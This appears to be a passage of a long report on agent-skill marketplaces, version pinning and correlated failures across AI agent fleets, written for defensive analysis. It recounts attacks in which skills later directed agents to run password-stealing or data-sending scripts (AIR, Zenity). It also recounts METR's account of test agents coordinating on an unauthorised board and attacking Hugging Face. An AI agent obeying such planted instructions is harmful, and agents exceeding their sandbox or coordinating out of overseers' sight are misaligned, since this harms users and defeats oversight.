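Version numbers are little help in identifying important updates. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,497 software-engineering skills from four marketplaces, of which only ClawHub, the public catalogue for OpenClaw, provided version information. On ClawHub, 969 skills had a single version and 12 had more than 20, with a maximum of 72. The team read the histories of the skills with many versions and found real development in some and repeated releases without substantive changes in others.

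### What an outdated skill costs

*Agent Skill Evolution* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on the same tasks with the oldest and newest versions of a real skill. The team designed each of the 80 tasks so that a rule added in the revision would apply, and the agents worked in an isolated copy of the project. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the required action in 62% of the tasks with the old skill and 81% with the new one. Devstral Small, an open model for programming, did so in 44% with the old skill and 80% with the new one.

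The final results did not always improve as much. On the 36 tasks with an automatic check of the finished work, Devstral rose from 39% correct to 63%, but Sonnet rose only from 67% to 69%, which could easily be chance. Perhaps Sonnet, the stronger model, often reached a correct result by its own method. Averaged over four agents, the gain in required actions also shrank by about half when the agents had to decide for themselves whether to open the skill, as they do in normal use.

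Many missed revisions are probably harmless. Of the 2,608 revisions that Wang and colleagues classified, 55% changed a rule or procedure, 19% changed only examples or code, and 14% changed only prose. When a revision changed only prose or examples, the rate at which four small models followed the skill's existing rules changed by less than two percentage points. Missing a revision that only tidied the wording would probably not affect the invoice company's payments.

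A skill can also become outdated without anyone editing it, because the software it describes has changed. Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Repo2Skill-Evo*, tested whether agents could repair such skills. They prepared skills for 57 software projects, took 105 later releases of those projects, and marked every line of each skill that the release had made wrong. The median was 92 lines per release. Each agent received the old skill and the complete list of code changes, and had to bring the skill up to date. The score was

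F1 = 2 × (outdated lines that the agent changed) ÷ (all outdated lines + all old lines that the agent changed).

If a skill has 92 outdated lines and an agent changes 64 of them along with 28 other lines, it scores 128 ÷ 184, or about 70%. The best of the six models, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 69.7%, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 29.9%. MiniMax changed less than a quarter of the outdated lines. GPT-5.4 changed three quarters of them but also altered many lines that weren't marked as outdated. On 20 of the hardest releases, telling the agents which files were affected raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so finding the right file was only part of the difficulty.

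These models date from early 2026, and newer ones would probably score higher. Duan and colleagues also chose releases that had made skills outdated, so their results can't show how often releases do this. They do show that a pinned skill can become outdated even though it hasn't changed. If the bank renames a field in its payment system, the invoice company's pinned skill will still contain the old name, and its hash will still match.

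### Copies that differ on purpose

A copy of a skill may differ from its source because its owner changed it deliberately. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) examined forks, the linked copies that GitHub users make of a whole project. Six popular skill collections had a total of 67,264 forks, but only 6,516 showed any activity more than five minutes after their creation. The team extracted 1,126 cases from these active forks in which someone had adapted an existing skill. The new owners had rewritten procedures, changed descriptions so that agents would find the skill, and converted skills for other tools or languages.

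The 429 diverged copies that Gao and colleagues counted therefore include some that were neglected and some that were changed on purpose, in unknown proportions. Suppose the marketplace version of the invoice skill lets agents pay up to 2,000 euros without asking, and the invoice company lowered the limit to 500 in its own copy. An automatic update that replaced the file would remove that safeguard. The company would do better to take the author's correction and keep its own limit, but someone would have to merge the two texts.

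Local changes can also introduce risks. Wu and colleagues found that 18.6% of adaptations added text matching security-sensitive patterns. That figure probably overstates the added risk, because Seddik compared adaptations with the exact version their owners had copied and found that most such lines replaced content of the same kind.

### The choice between pinning and automatic updating

Copying and pinning both keep a deployment on an old version, but a pinned deployment still has a link to its source, so the operator can learn that a newer version exists and compare the two before deciding whether to update.

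| | Automatic updating | Copying | Pinning with a link to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A repair at the source | Reaches nearly every deployment | Reaches about a fifth of public copies | Waits for the operator's decision |
| A fault at the source | Reaches nearly every deployment | Reaches mainly people who copy afterwards | Waits for the operator's decision |
| Finding affected deployments | Needs a log of past versions | Needs a search that misses edited and private copies | Needs an accurate manifest |
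| Main burden on the operator | Detecting bad updates quickly | Looking for repairs | Reviewing updates promptly |

The argument for automatic updating is that operators often don't update when they have to do it themselves. An earlier study by Kula and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, found that 81.5% of software systems had not updated dependencies with known vulnerabilities. Those systems had declared their dependencies, so their owners could have found out about the newer versions. A delay in one project also delays the projects that depend on it. The mapping library gdal copied in a security fix within three days, but the fix took at least 61 days to reach the 20,768 projects that depend on gdal.

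Pinning helps keep the invoice company's March tests relevant and gives the company time to notice a bad update, whether the author made a mistake or an intruder took over the author's account.

Whether pinning or automatic updating does less harm depends largely on how quickly the company reviews updates. Suppose a fault in the current skill misdirects 10 payments a day across the fleet, and the author publishes a repair. If the company takes 30 days to review it, the fault misdirects 300 more payments. Suppose also that a bad update would misdirect 200 payments a day until the author withdrew it two days later. With automatic updating, it would misdirect 400 payments, all of which a competent review would prevent. If repairs and bad updates were equally common, pinning would be slightly better. If reviews took ten days, the fault would misdirect only 100 payments during the review, and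 pinning would be better unless repairs were more than four times as common as bad updates.

An operator can decide how to update each skill based on the damage a fault in it could do. The invoice company could let a skill that formats monthly reports update itself, perhaps in a few deployments first, and pin the skill that checks bank accounts. Installing security repairs automatically and reviewing everything else would require labels that reliably separate the two, and the results from Huang and colleagues and from Cao and colleagues give little reason to trust the labels that authors use now.

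Seddik recommends that platforms distribute skills as references to a particular version instead of having users copy them. This would spare the invoice skill's author most of the search for affected copies, and it would let the invoice company learn of the correction in May. The company would still need a named person to review the correction by a deadline. Otherwise, its pinned deployments could keep accepting the wrong bank accounts for as long as a forgotten copy would.

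## Why one fault in a fleet differs from many separate faults

One uncorrected mistake in the invoice skill puts the payments of all 4,000 clients at risk. Four thousand unrelated mistakes, one in each deployment, could cost the clients just as much on average, but the losses would cluster differently and take a different amount of work to stop.

Suppose a fault sends the payment to the wrong account in 1 of every 10,000 runs. The fleet makes 200,000 runs a day, so it misdirects about 20 payments daily. A single deployment makes 50 runs a day, and its chance of at least one wrong payment that day is 1 − 0.9999^50, or about 0.5%. The average client waits 200 days for the first one, which looks like an isolated error in an agent that has worked well for months. Only someone who collects reports from all the clients can see that the error occurs about 20 times a day.

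The argument for governing the fleet as a whole includes four claims beyond this arithmetic: deployments share components, shared components produce shared errors, shared errors arrive together, and reviewing deployments one at a time therefore misjudges the risk. Each claim needs qualification.

### How much deployments share

The invoice company's deployments share components by design, since the company sells one product to 4,000 clients. Competing products often share them too. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini model families, apart from those of Chinese developers, who run their own models. A client who left the invoice company for a competitor might well end up on the same model. Staufer and colleagues warn that a price change,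 an outage or a decline in safety at one provider could affect many products at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which takes an insurer's view of agents, adds that many businesses' risks can shift together when a provider retires a popular model.

The figure of three families overstates how much the agents share, because each family contains many models. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that a single provider maintains several model lines that fail in different ways. Nine of the 30 agents also let customers choose between providers, which reduces sharing only if customers choose differently. The index counts products, so it can't show how many deployments run on each model, and it leaves out specialised products such as the invoice agent.

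### Whether shared components produce shared errors

Critics of shared algorithms borrowed the word "monoculture" from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's crop if every field holds the same variety. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, to hire one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates by its own judgement or use an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either firm's judgement, so each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does. Yet for some levels of accuracy, the two hires are worse on average than if both firms had used their own judgement. The second firm to hire has to take the algorithm's next choice, when an independent ranking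 would often have given it a better candidate.

This result depends on two firms choosing from one pool. The invoice company's clients don't compete for invoices, so the theorem doesn't show that a shared agent makes their payments less accurate. Even in hiring, the damage may be limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how large the loss can be in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to seriously threaten overall welfare.

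Copies of one model can't be expected to correct each other's errors, but different models might. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. In a collection of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed two to seven percentage points more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

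Some of this agreement arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, corrected for this in a study of 38 models on ten sets of questions. They estimated how often two models would give the same wrong answer by chance, based on how often each was wrong and how strongly the wrong answers attracted the other 36 models. They then computed

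κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement),

which is zero if two models fail together only as often as chance would have it. The team also measured how much structure the models' free-form writing had in common, by checking how well a compression program could shrink two models' texts together. Among the pairs with the most similar writing, κ averaged 0.167. Among the most different pairs it averaged 0.086, about half as much but still above chance.

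*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to forecast the outcomes of 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. That figure exaggerates how far the models share mistaken beliefs, because of how the paper measures error. It defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because both would be compared with the same outcomes.

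These studies show that a company gains less independence than it might expect by moving some of its clients to another provider. They don't measure the correlation between two of the invoice company's deployments, because the researchers gave different models the same questions, while the company runs one model on different invoices. Two copies with the same weakness will fail on the same day only if both receive an invoice that triggers it.

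### When shared errors arrive together

Let N be the number of deployments, p the chance that any one of them makes a serious error on a given day, and r the correlation between the failures of two deployments. If r is 0, a failure in one has no bearing on the chance of a failure in the other. If r is 1, they always fail together. On average Np deployments fail in a day, and the variance of that number is

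Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r].

If N deployments fail independently, each with probability p, the number of failures has variance Np(1 − p). If the failures of every pair of deployments have correlation r, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)r. A fleet of 4,000 deployments has about eight million pairs, so even a weak correlation matters.

Suppose p is 1%, so 40 of the 4,000 deployments fail on an average day. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far a typical day is from that average. The last column of the table shows how many fully independent deployments would spread the risk equally well.

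| Correlation r | Standard deviation | Equivalent number of independent deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4,000 |
| 0.001 | 14 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 98 |
| 0.1 | 126 | 10 |
| 1 | 398 | 1 |

If r is 0, nearly every day has between 20 and 60 failures. If r is 0.1 and one deployment fails, the chance that another given deployment fails the same day rises from 1% to about 11%. The average is still 40 failures a day, but the standard deviation is 126. Since the number of failures can't fall below zero, this implies many quiet days and a few very bad ones. In a common statistical model with these values, 57% of days have no failures, about 10% have more than 100, and about 2.5% have more than 400.

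Enlarging a fleet doesn't remove the risk from correlated failures. If each of N deployments fails with probability p, and the correlation between any two failures is r, the variance of the share that fail is p(1 − p)[(1 − r)/N + r]. As N grows, (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero, but r stays. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) call the variance that persists a floor. They measured it for seven language models that made trading decisions in 64 scenarios. After removing each model's normal response to the gap between an asset's price and its value, they found that averaging over any number of such models would eliminate only about half of the remaining variance. More capable models were more strongly correlated, although seven models are a small sample for establishing a trend.

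Ordinary software has produced a failure with a correlation close to 1. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. Computers that loaded the file crashed, and many crashed again whenever they restarted. Years of records from a single computer would have given no warning of this. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected, less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the crashes grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had already crashed could not download the repair, so staff had to delete the file by hand. Some customers had chosen to stay on an older release of the program, but that setting did not cover configuration files, so they received the faulty one too.

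Faults in AI agents are often less synchronised. Anthropic's server faults in 2025 affected a varying share of requests, and automatic updates may wait until each deployment restarts. The invoice company could estimate r from its own records. If the daily number of failing deployments had a standard deviation of 20 instead of 6, the formula would give an r of about 0.002. But if no bad update arrived while the company kept these records, the estimate would leave out the event that matters most. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) regard this as the main unsolved problem in measuring a fleet's risk, because shocks that affect every agent are too rare to estimate from past frequencies.

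### Copies that act together

Agents can also fail together because they influence one another. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model. Most or all of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

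Several of METR's findings suggest that communication mattered. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. Participation had been about 20% until one agent confirmed that an approach worked. In a sample of 30 agents, nine had assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

Other findings point to the agents' common origin. Two agents started message boards about five hours apart, the second without knowing of the first. Agents often understood messages that seemed too terse for an outsider. METR thinks this may be because the sender and the reader were the same or similar models with similar tasks. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Many were also in the same predicament, because OpenAI had unintentionally given them tasks that were impossible to solve by the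 permitted means.

The counts don't show which of these explanations is right. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board, so sharing a model was not enough to make every copy behave the same way. But the 90% figure covers only agents that were already active on the board, and METR did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. Most plausibly, similar training and tasks made many agents ready to cooperate, and they coordinated through the board. To test this, OpenAI would have to run the same agents without a board, and then a mix of different models with one.

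Nagaraj and Lee describe how such influence can spread. If each agent can reach c others on average and wins over each of them with probability q, the outcome depends on β = cq. Below 1, the spread dies out. Above 1, it can reach a large share S of the fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS).

If β is 2, S is about 80%. On a board with 1,200 readers, β would exceed 1 even if each agent won over only one reader in 1,000. The formula assumes random links between agents, so it is only a rough guide for a board that everyone reads. Dividing the fleet into four groups that can't communicate would limit an outbreak that began in one place to about 20% of the fleet. Using different models would not necessarily help. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents with different models and independent faults can still fail together if they rely on one another more under stress.

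The invoice company's deployments don't exchange messages, so the failures they have in common must come from shared components or similar invoices. If the company gave them a shared memory, a false bank account that one agent recorded could mislead the others.

### What a review of one deployment misses

A reviewer who examines one deployment closely enough can estimate p, and therefore the average number of failures in the fleet. Correlation doesn't change that average. If the company cared only about its average loss, it could review one deployment and multiply the result by 4,000.

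Its staff, however, have to deal with the days when many failures occur. Suppose they can correct the payments of 100 clients a day. If failures are independent and average 40 a day, the staff will almost never fall behind. If failures are correlated, with the same average and an r of 0.1, the staff will have more than they can correct on about one day in ten, and the backlog from the worst days could take most of a week to clear.

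Nagaraj and Lee measure this danger by the average harm on the worst days. In their model, a common shock occurs on a share s of days and does harm M to each deployment, and separate faults add an average harm m. For a large fleet, the average harm per deployment over the worst share w of days is

Ms/w + m,

provided s is no greater than w. The average over all days is Ms + m.

Suppose a bad update reaches the invoice fleet on one day in 100 and causes ten wrong payments per deployment that day. Separate faults cause another 20 wrong payments a day across the fleet, or 0.005 per deployment. The daily average is then 0.105 wrong payments per deployment, or 420 for the fleet. Over the worst 5% of days, the average rises to 2.005 per deployment, or about 8,000 for the fleet. A reviewer who checked on an ordinary day would find only the 0.005 per deployment from separate faults.

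Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention or less sharing, not monitoring, can reduce the worst harm. But they assume that the harm is irreversible and that no reviewer can intercept it. The invoice company could avoid that situation by holding every payment to a new account for a day, which would give its staff time to stop a bad batch. Their numerical examples are illustrations, not estimates for real fleets.

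Shared components can make a single review more valuable, because one thorough test of the model is evidence about all 4,000 deployments. Staufer and colleagues argue similarly that if most products on the market depend on a few models, evaluators can concentrate on those. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer adds that this dependence creates opportunities for monitoring. The reviewer would still have to estimate what happens if every deployment fails at once and look for rare faults that a small trial would usually miss.

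### The case for a uniform fleet

Uniformity clearly helps with the fault that misdirects one payment in 10,000. If the whole fleet has the same fault, 20 similar complaints could arrive on the first day. If the company finds the cause and repairs every deployment by the end of the second day, the fault will have misdirected about 40 payments. If every deployment had its own fault with the same error rate, each fault would have to misdirect at least one payment before anyone could discover it. The company would face at least 4,000 wrong payments over several years, and 4,000 separate investigations.

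This advantage depends on someone comparing the complaints and on the repair reaching every deployment. A company that handles each complaint separately learns no more from a uniform fleet than from a mixed one. The repair must also arrive before most of the harm is done. A two-day delay is tolerable when a fault causes 20 wrong payments a day, but it could mean 80,000 wrong payments when a bad update misdirects ten payments per deployment on its first day.

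Common behaviour among models can also be useful when their information is right, though it can do damage when that information is wrong. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, prices followed the true value of an asset more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only language models trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline.

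A mixed fleet has its own drawbacks. If the invoice company moved half its clients to a second model that misdirected two payments in 10,000, the fleet would make 30 errors a day instead of 20. The company would also have to test every skill and instruction on both models. If each model had an independent 1% chance of a bad update on any day, bad updates would occur on about 2% of days instead of 1%. Each would usually affect 2,000 clients instead of 4,000, and both models would fail on the same day only about once in 10,000 days. The average number of clients affected per day would be the same, so the company would benefit from the split only if one large failure hurt it more than two failures of half the size.

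Even this gain shrinks if the two models tend to make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

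The invoice company could therefore keep one model for the whole fleet and use a second one only to check payments to new accounts. Most of the work would stay uniform and easy to repair, and the company would have a separate check where a mistake costs the most. Since models from different providers often share errors, it should choose the second model by testing it on invoices the main model got wrong.

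## How skill marketplaces approve skills and handle later changes

Many of the 1,000 businesses that installed the invoice skill from a public marketplace have probably never read it. They installed it because the marketplace had approved it. That approval may apply to the skill's publisher, its name, its files as they were at one moment, or one exact release. Anything the approval doesn't cover can change later while the marketplace still shows the skill as approved.

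### What an approval covers

When a marketplace approves a publisher, the approval also covers everything that publisher releases later. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw agents, lists some publishers as official. According to OpenClaw's *Skills CLI*, the agent looks up ClawHub's verdict on a community release before downloading it, but skips this check for official publishers. An intruder who took over an official account could therefore get a harmful release to users without the check.

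Approving a skill by name is even weaker, because the name can pass to a new owner. OpenClaw's *CLI* describes how an owner can rename a skill, merge it into another or transfer it to someone else. ClawHub's moderation notes, which the Tessl registry republishes, add that a transferred package keeps its statistics, releases and history. If the invoice skill were in a transferred package, the new owner would inherit its download count, and the 1,000 businesses might not notice that someone else was now writing the updates.

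Whether a marketplace's approval of a skill's files lasts depends on who stores them. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared several marketplaces. ClawHub, with 18,412 skills in March 2026, stores the files itself. Vercel, a web-hosting company, runs skills.sh, which listed 86,800 skills but left the files in their authors' own projects, so an author can change what people install without submitting anything to the marketplace. The team found 21,800 listed skills that were no longer in the projects the listings pointed to. Another 121 pointed to seven abandoned projects whose addresses someone else could take over, and one of those skills had more than 1,000 recorded installations.

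The narrowest approval covers a single hash. ClawHub packs each release into one bundle and computes its SHA-256 hash, so a verdict applies only to those exact bytes. It doesn't cover outside content, such as a web page of tax rules. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use, because the agent may later use something the marketplace never examined.

### The malicious skills on ClawHub

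The first large case, in February 2026, mainly involved skills that nobody had screened. Koi (2026), a security company, examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and reported that 341 were malicious, 335 of them apparently from one campaign. Many were disguised as cryptocurrency tools or video summarisers, another 28 were disguised as software updaters, and 29 used variants of ClawHub's name. Most tried to install programs that steal passwords and other private data. By 16 February, Koi had counted 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700, which lowered the share from about 12% to under 8%.

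Other researchers also found malicious skills, but their figures for how common they are differ widely. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Bitdefender found harmful content in about 17% of the skills it analysed, and that Trend Micro separately confirmed skills that spread password-stealing software. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* confirmed 76 malicious payloads across 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh, or about 2%. At least eight of the malicious skills were still available when Snyk published. Li cites a study of 98,380 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious from their behaviour, or under 0.2%.

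These teams examined different catalogues at different times and used different standards of proof, so none of the figures gives a general rate. The security companies also sell protection against such skills, and Palo Alto Networks now sells Koi's product.

ClawHub responded by submitting every release to VirusTotal, a service that checks files against known malware. OpenClaw's announcement describes the procedure. ClawHub first looks up the bundle's hash. If VirusTotal has no analysis of that bundle, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model examines the instructions and scripts. ClawHub automatically approves a release with a "benign" verdict, attaches a warning to a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It repeats the scan daily.

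ClawHub has since added its own scanner, ClawScan, and one from NVIDIA. Researchers have shown that scanners miss harmful skills, including five that Unit 42 found unblocked on ClawHub between February and May 2026.

### AIR's test with an outside page

The skills Koi described were already harmful when it examined them, so a good enough check before publication could have stopped them. In June 2026 the security company AIR published a test in which the harmful part arrived only after approval. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR wrote a skill, brand-landingpage, that offered to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a GitHub collection with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, which are bookmarks that many people take as a sign of quality. The maintainers accepted the skill after a few days, and AIR then advertised it on Instagram.

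The skill directed agents to a web address that AIR controlled for instructions on installing a Stitch component. At first the address led to Google's genuine documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which says it received these from about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts.

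The skills.sh audit page *brand-landingpage* (2026) provides outside evidence that the skill passed a check, showing a "Pass" from the security company Gen dated 23 April. Gen's scanner detected that the skill sent agents to an outside page, but treated AIR's address as "the vendor's domain" and the download as ordinary setup. The figure of 26,000 and the claim that AIR could have taken full control of the agents come only from AIR. AIR was about to launch a marketplace of vetted skills, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look large.

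The weakness doesn't depend on the exact number. Nothing in the skill's folder changed when AIR replaced the page, so the hash still matched and a rescan would have found nothing new. Pinning the skill would not have helped either.

An honest author can also create this risk by letting a web address expire. *Partnering with Air*, by AIR's investor Sequoia Capital, reports that AIR later found 925 available skills that relied on dead links. AIR registered the addresses and says this gave it control of about 134,000 agents.

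A scanner can at least warn that a skill depends on something outside its folder. In March 2026, Snyk's scanner gave a medium-risk warning to a skill for controlling agents on the Airtop service because the skill relied on an outside address that could direct the agent (skills.sh, *airtop-agents*, 2026). But the skill's purpose is to connect to Airtop, and a marketplace that refused every skill with an outside connection would exclude much of what people want agents to do.

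### The skills.sh campaign

*Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, published by the security company Zenity in August 2026, describes a real attack in which an attacker changed skills' files after they were listed on a marketplace. On 2 July, someone copied the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, to set up an imitation. The copied skills were on the marketplace skills.sh by 5 July, when their files were still identical to the genuine ones. On 11 July the attacker changed the setup instructions so that an agent following them would run a program that searched the computer for passwords and access keys. That day the skills were on the marketplace's trending list, and six of them had 46,600 installs in total.

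They stayed available for another three weeks. Zenity noticed them late on 1 August and reported them. Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the listings and projects within 12 hours. The same attacker had also published two ordinary software packages on PyPI, the main public package index for Python. Other researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within one hour.

The reports about the PyPI packages support Zenity's account of the attacker, and the Internet Archive has a copy of the trending list from 11 July. The evidence that the skills led agents to run the password-stealing program comes from Zenity's own tests. Vercel and Microsoft removed everything Zenity had reported, so they presumably found the evidence convincing.

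By 2 August the counters on skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the whole family of skills. That total doesn't measure the number of victims. The counters record installations, so a person who installed six skills added six to the total. Several of the skills had counts near 300,000, and if everyone had installed all six together, 1.7 million would correspond to about 280,000 installations of the set. skills.sh removes duplicates hourly, so a server that reinstalled the skills every night would presumably be counted each time. An agent that installed a skill also didn't necessarily run the harmful program, because the altered instructions applied only when the agent had to set up Paperclip itself.

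The marketplace's counters also miss people who haven't agreed to share their installation data and people who copy a skill directly from another project. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack affected.

Removing the listings prevented new installations from skills.sh but did not delete the skill folders already on users' computers. Zenity warns that copies may also remain in other projects and catalogues. A corrected version would have reached few of those, because only about a fifth of public copies pick up a later edit of their source. Here the source had disappeared, so an agent that checked it for updates would have found no clean version to install. Deleting a skill also does not undo a theft that has already happened. Zenity advises anyone whose agent ran the program to treat the whole computer as compromised and replace the passwords and keys that were on it.

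### Which change each measure would catch

Marketplaces and operators have several ways to deal with changes after approval, and each works against some changes only.

| Measure | Change it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each release | Any edit to the approved files | A changed outside page |
| Repeated scanning | Malware that scanners learn to recognise after approval | Harm that the scanners still don't recognise |
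| Publisher verification | A release by someone with no right to the name | A bad release by the verified publisher |
| Signature | An alteration after the publisher signed the files | Bad files signed by the publisher, or by a thief with the signing key |
| Unchangeable releases | New content under an old version number | A bad release under a new number |
| Pinning | Any later release, including repairs | A fault in the pinned release |
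| Declared permissions | An update that needs access it hasn't declared | Misuse of access that the user has granted |
| Curated catalogue | A release that the curator examines and rejects | A change that the curator doesn't examine |
| Removal from installed agents | A release that turns out to be harmful after installation | Damage already done, and unlinked copies |

A hash protects users only if the program that installs the skill checks the downloaded files against it. OSV's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how OpenClaw could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing this check. A release in April 2026 fixed this. OpenClaw now verifies the downloaded bytes of current plugin packages and records their hashes for later updates. For skills, the update command checks whether the installed files match a known release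 and, by default, doesn't overwrite them if they don't match. This default would prevent an automatic update from overwriting the invoice company's own 500-euro limit.

ClawHub can also attach its verdicts and hashes to more than single skills. OpenClaw's experimental catalogue lists complete agent packages by exact version and SHA-256. An operator could use such a listing to approve a combination of components at once, but would still have to deal separately with a hosted model or an outside page.

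Publisher verification has become stricter for packages. A package whose name begins with an organisation's name can come only from that organisation's account, and OpenClaw does not let publishers label their own listings "verified" or "audited". OpenClaw says a publisher can also connect a package to one GitHub project and one automated release procedure, so that it doesn't have to store a long-lasting password there. Such a connection, like a signature, shows where a release came from but is little evidence that the release is safe. The attacker in Zenity's case published one of the PyPI packages through a verified GitHub connection, using a GitHub project that the attacker owned.

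Pinning would have helped some users in that case. An operator who pinned the skills on 6 July would have kept the clean setup instructions, but one who did so on 12 July would have kept the harmful ones. ClawHub's pin command records the reason for a pin, and even a forced update leaves the pinned skill unchanged. If the invoice company pins a release because the next one is faulty, a later employee can use the recorded reason to decide when to remove the pin.

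Declared permissions let a reviewer compare the access a skill requests with what it is supposed to do. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says that ClawHub checks whether a release's name, description, requested access and contents are consistent. A reviewer would notice if an invoice skill suddenly requested access to the company's source code, but one that approved false bank accounts might need no new access, because the agent already has permission to prepare payments.

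ClawHub also has a rule that bears on changeable instructions. OpenClaw's *Acceptable usage* forbids hidden or misleading requirements to run outside code, including code always fetched from the newest release if reviewers can't readily examine it. ClawHub could have rejected AIR's skill under a strict reading of this rule. But the rule only works if someone recognises the problem, and Gen's scanner had detected the outside address and accepted it.

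How well a curated catalogue protects its users depends on how often the curator rechecks the skills in it. Human maintainers approved AIR's skill for the GitHub collection while the outside page was still genuine. The invoice company could run its own stricter catalogue, let its agents install skills only from there, and store copies of every outside document in it.

ClawHub has little control over a skill once it is installed. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* says ClawHub can hide or revoke listings and ban publishers, and OpenClaw adds that ClawHub can block downloads and installations of unsafe releases. But the user has to run an uninstall command to remove a skill from an agent. In OpenClaw's separate library for personal skills, removing a skill preserves any versions that existing sessions have already selected.

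An operator therefore has to find out when an installed release is no longer considered safe. OpenClaw has a command that looks up ClawHub's current verdict on an installed release, and the invoice company could run it every night on all 4,000 deployments. The command reads the stored verdict and doesn't start a new scan, so the result is only as current as ClawHub's last scan. Skills from skills.sh are labeled "Not scanned by ClawHub" and keep that label when they are updated.

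According to OpenClaw's *Security*, ClawHub normally publishes vulnerabilities in its own online service only if there is evidence that they affected users, or if users need to do something such as change a password. Anyone who finds a flaw in a third party's skill has to report it to the skill's publisher, who may not tell the businesses that installed the skill.

### Eight measures from the 2026 survey

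Li's July 2026 survey, *Dynamic Agent Skills*, proposes eight measures for any system that stores and shares skills:

1. A scanner at admission that combines fixed rules, analysis by a language model, a trial run in isolation and a check of the skill's origin.
2. A monitor for manipulated descriptions, which can make a skill rank higher in searches or lead agents to choose it for the wrong tasks.
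3. A manifest for each package that lists its dependencies, permissions, network addresses, allowed tools and any models it contains.
4. A check before each use of whether the skill is suitable for the current request.
5. Limits on the running skill's access to files and networks, on what its output can reveal and on any model inside it.
6. A log of every addition, revision, merger, split and removal.
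7. A release decision based on general policy and on the standards of the field, such as medicine.
8. Marketplace rules for ownership, takedown, repair and abandoned projects, and for telling users what a skill can do.

The manifest would have listed the outside address that AIR's skill used, and limits on the running skill could have kept an agent from downloading the script. A check before each use might have stopped the Paperclip skills, but only if it examined the changed setup instructions. The log would help most afterwards, when an operator needs to know which runs used a harmful release.

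Field-specific checks can be demanding. Li cites an automated audit of 75 medical research skills in which 57% did not qualify even for a limited release. The audit agreed only moderately with human experts, scoring 0.449 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. A marketplace that relied on such an audit alone would probably reject some acceptable skills and release some that experts would hold back.

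Li found many studies of attacks and partial defences but few systems that protect skills from their creation to their removal. There is little evidence yet of how well the eight measures would work together or what they would cost. Several also require access that a marketplace doesn't have. ClawHub can examine a bundle, but the invoice company controls which files its agents can open and whether they can reach the bank.

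### Open publishing and prior review

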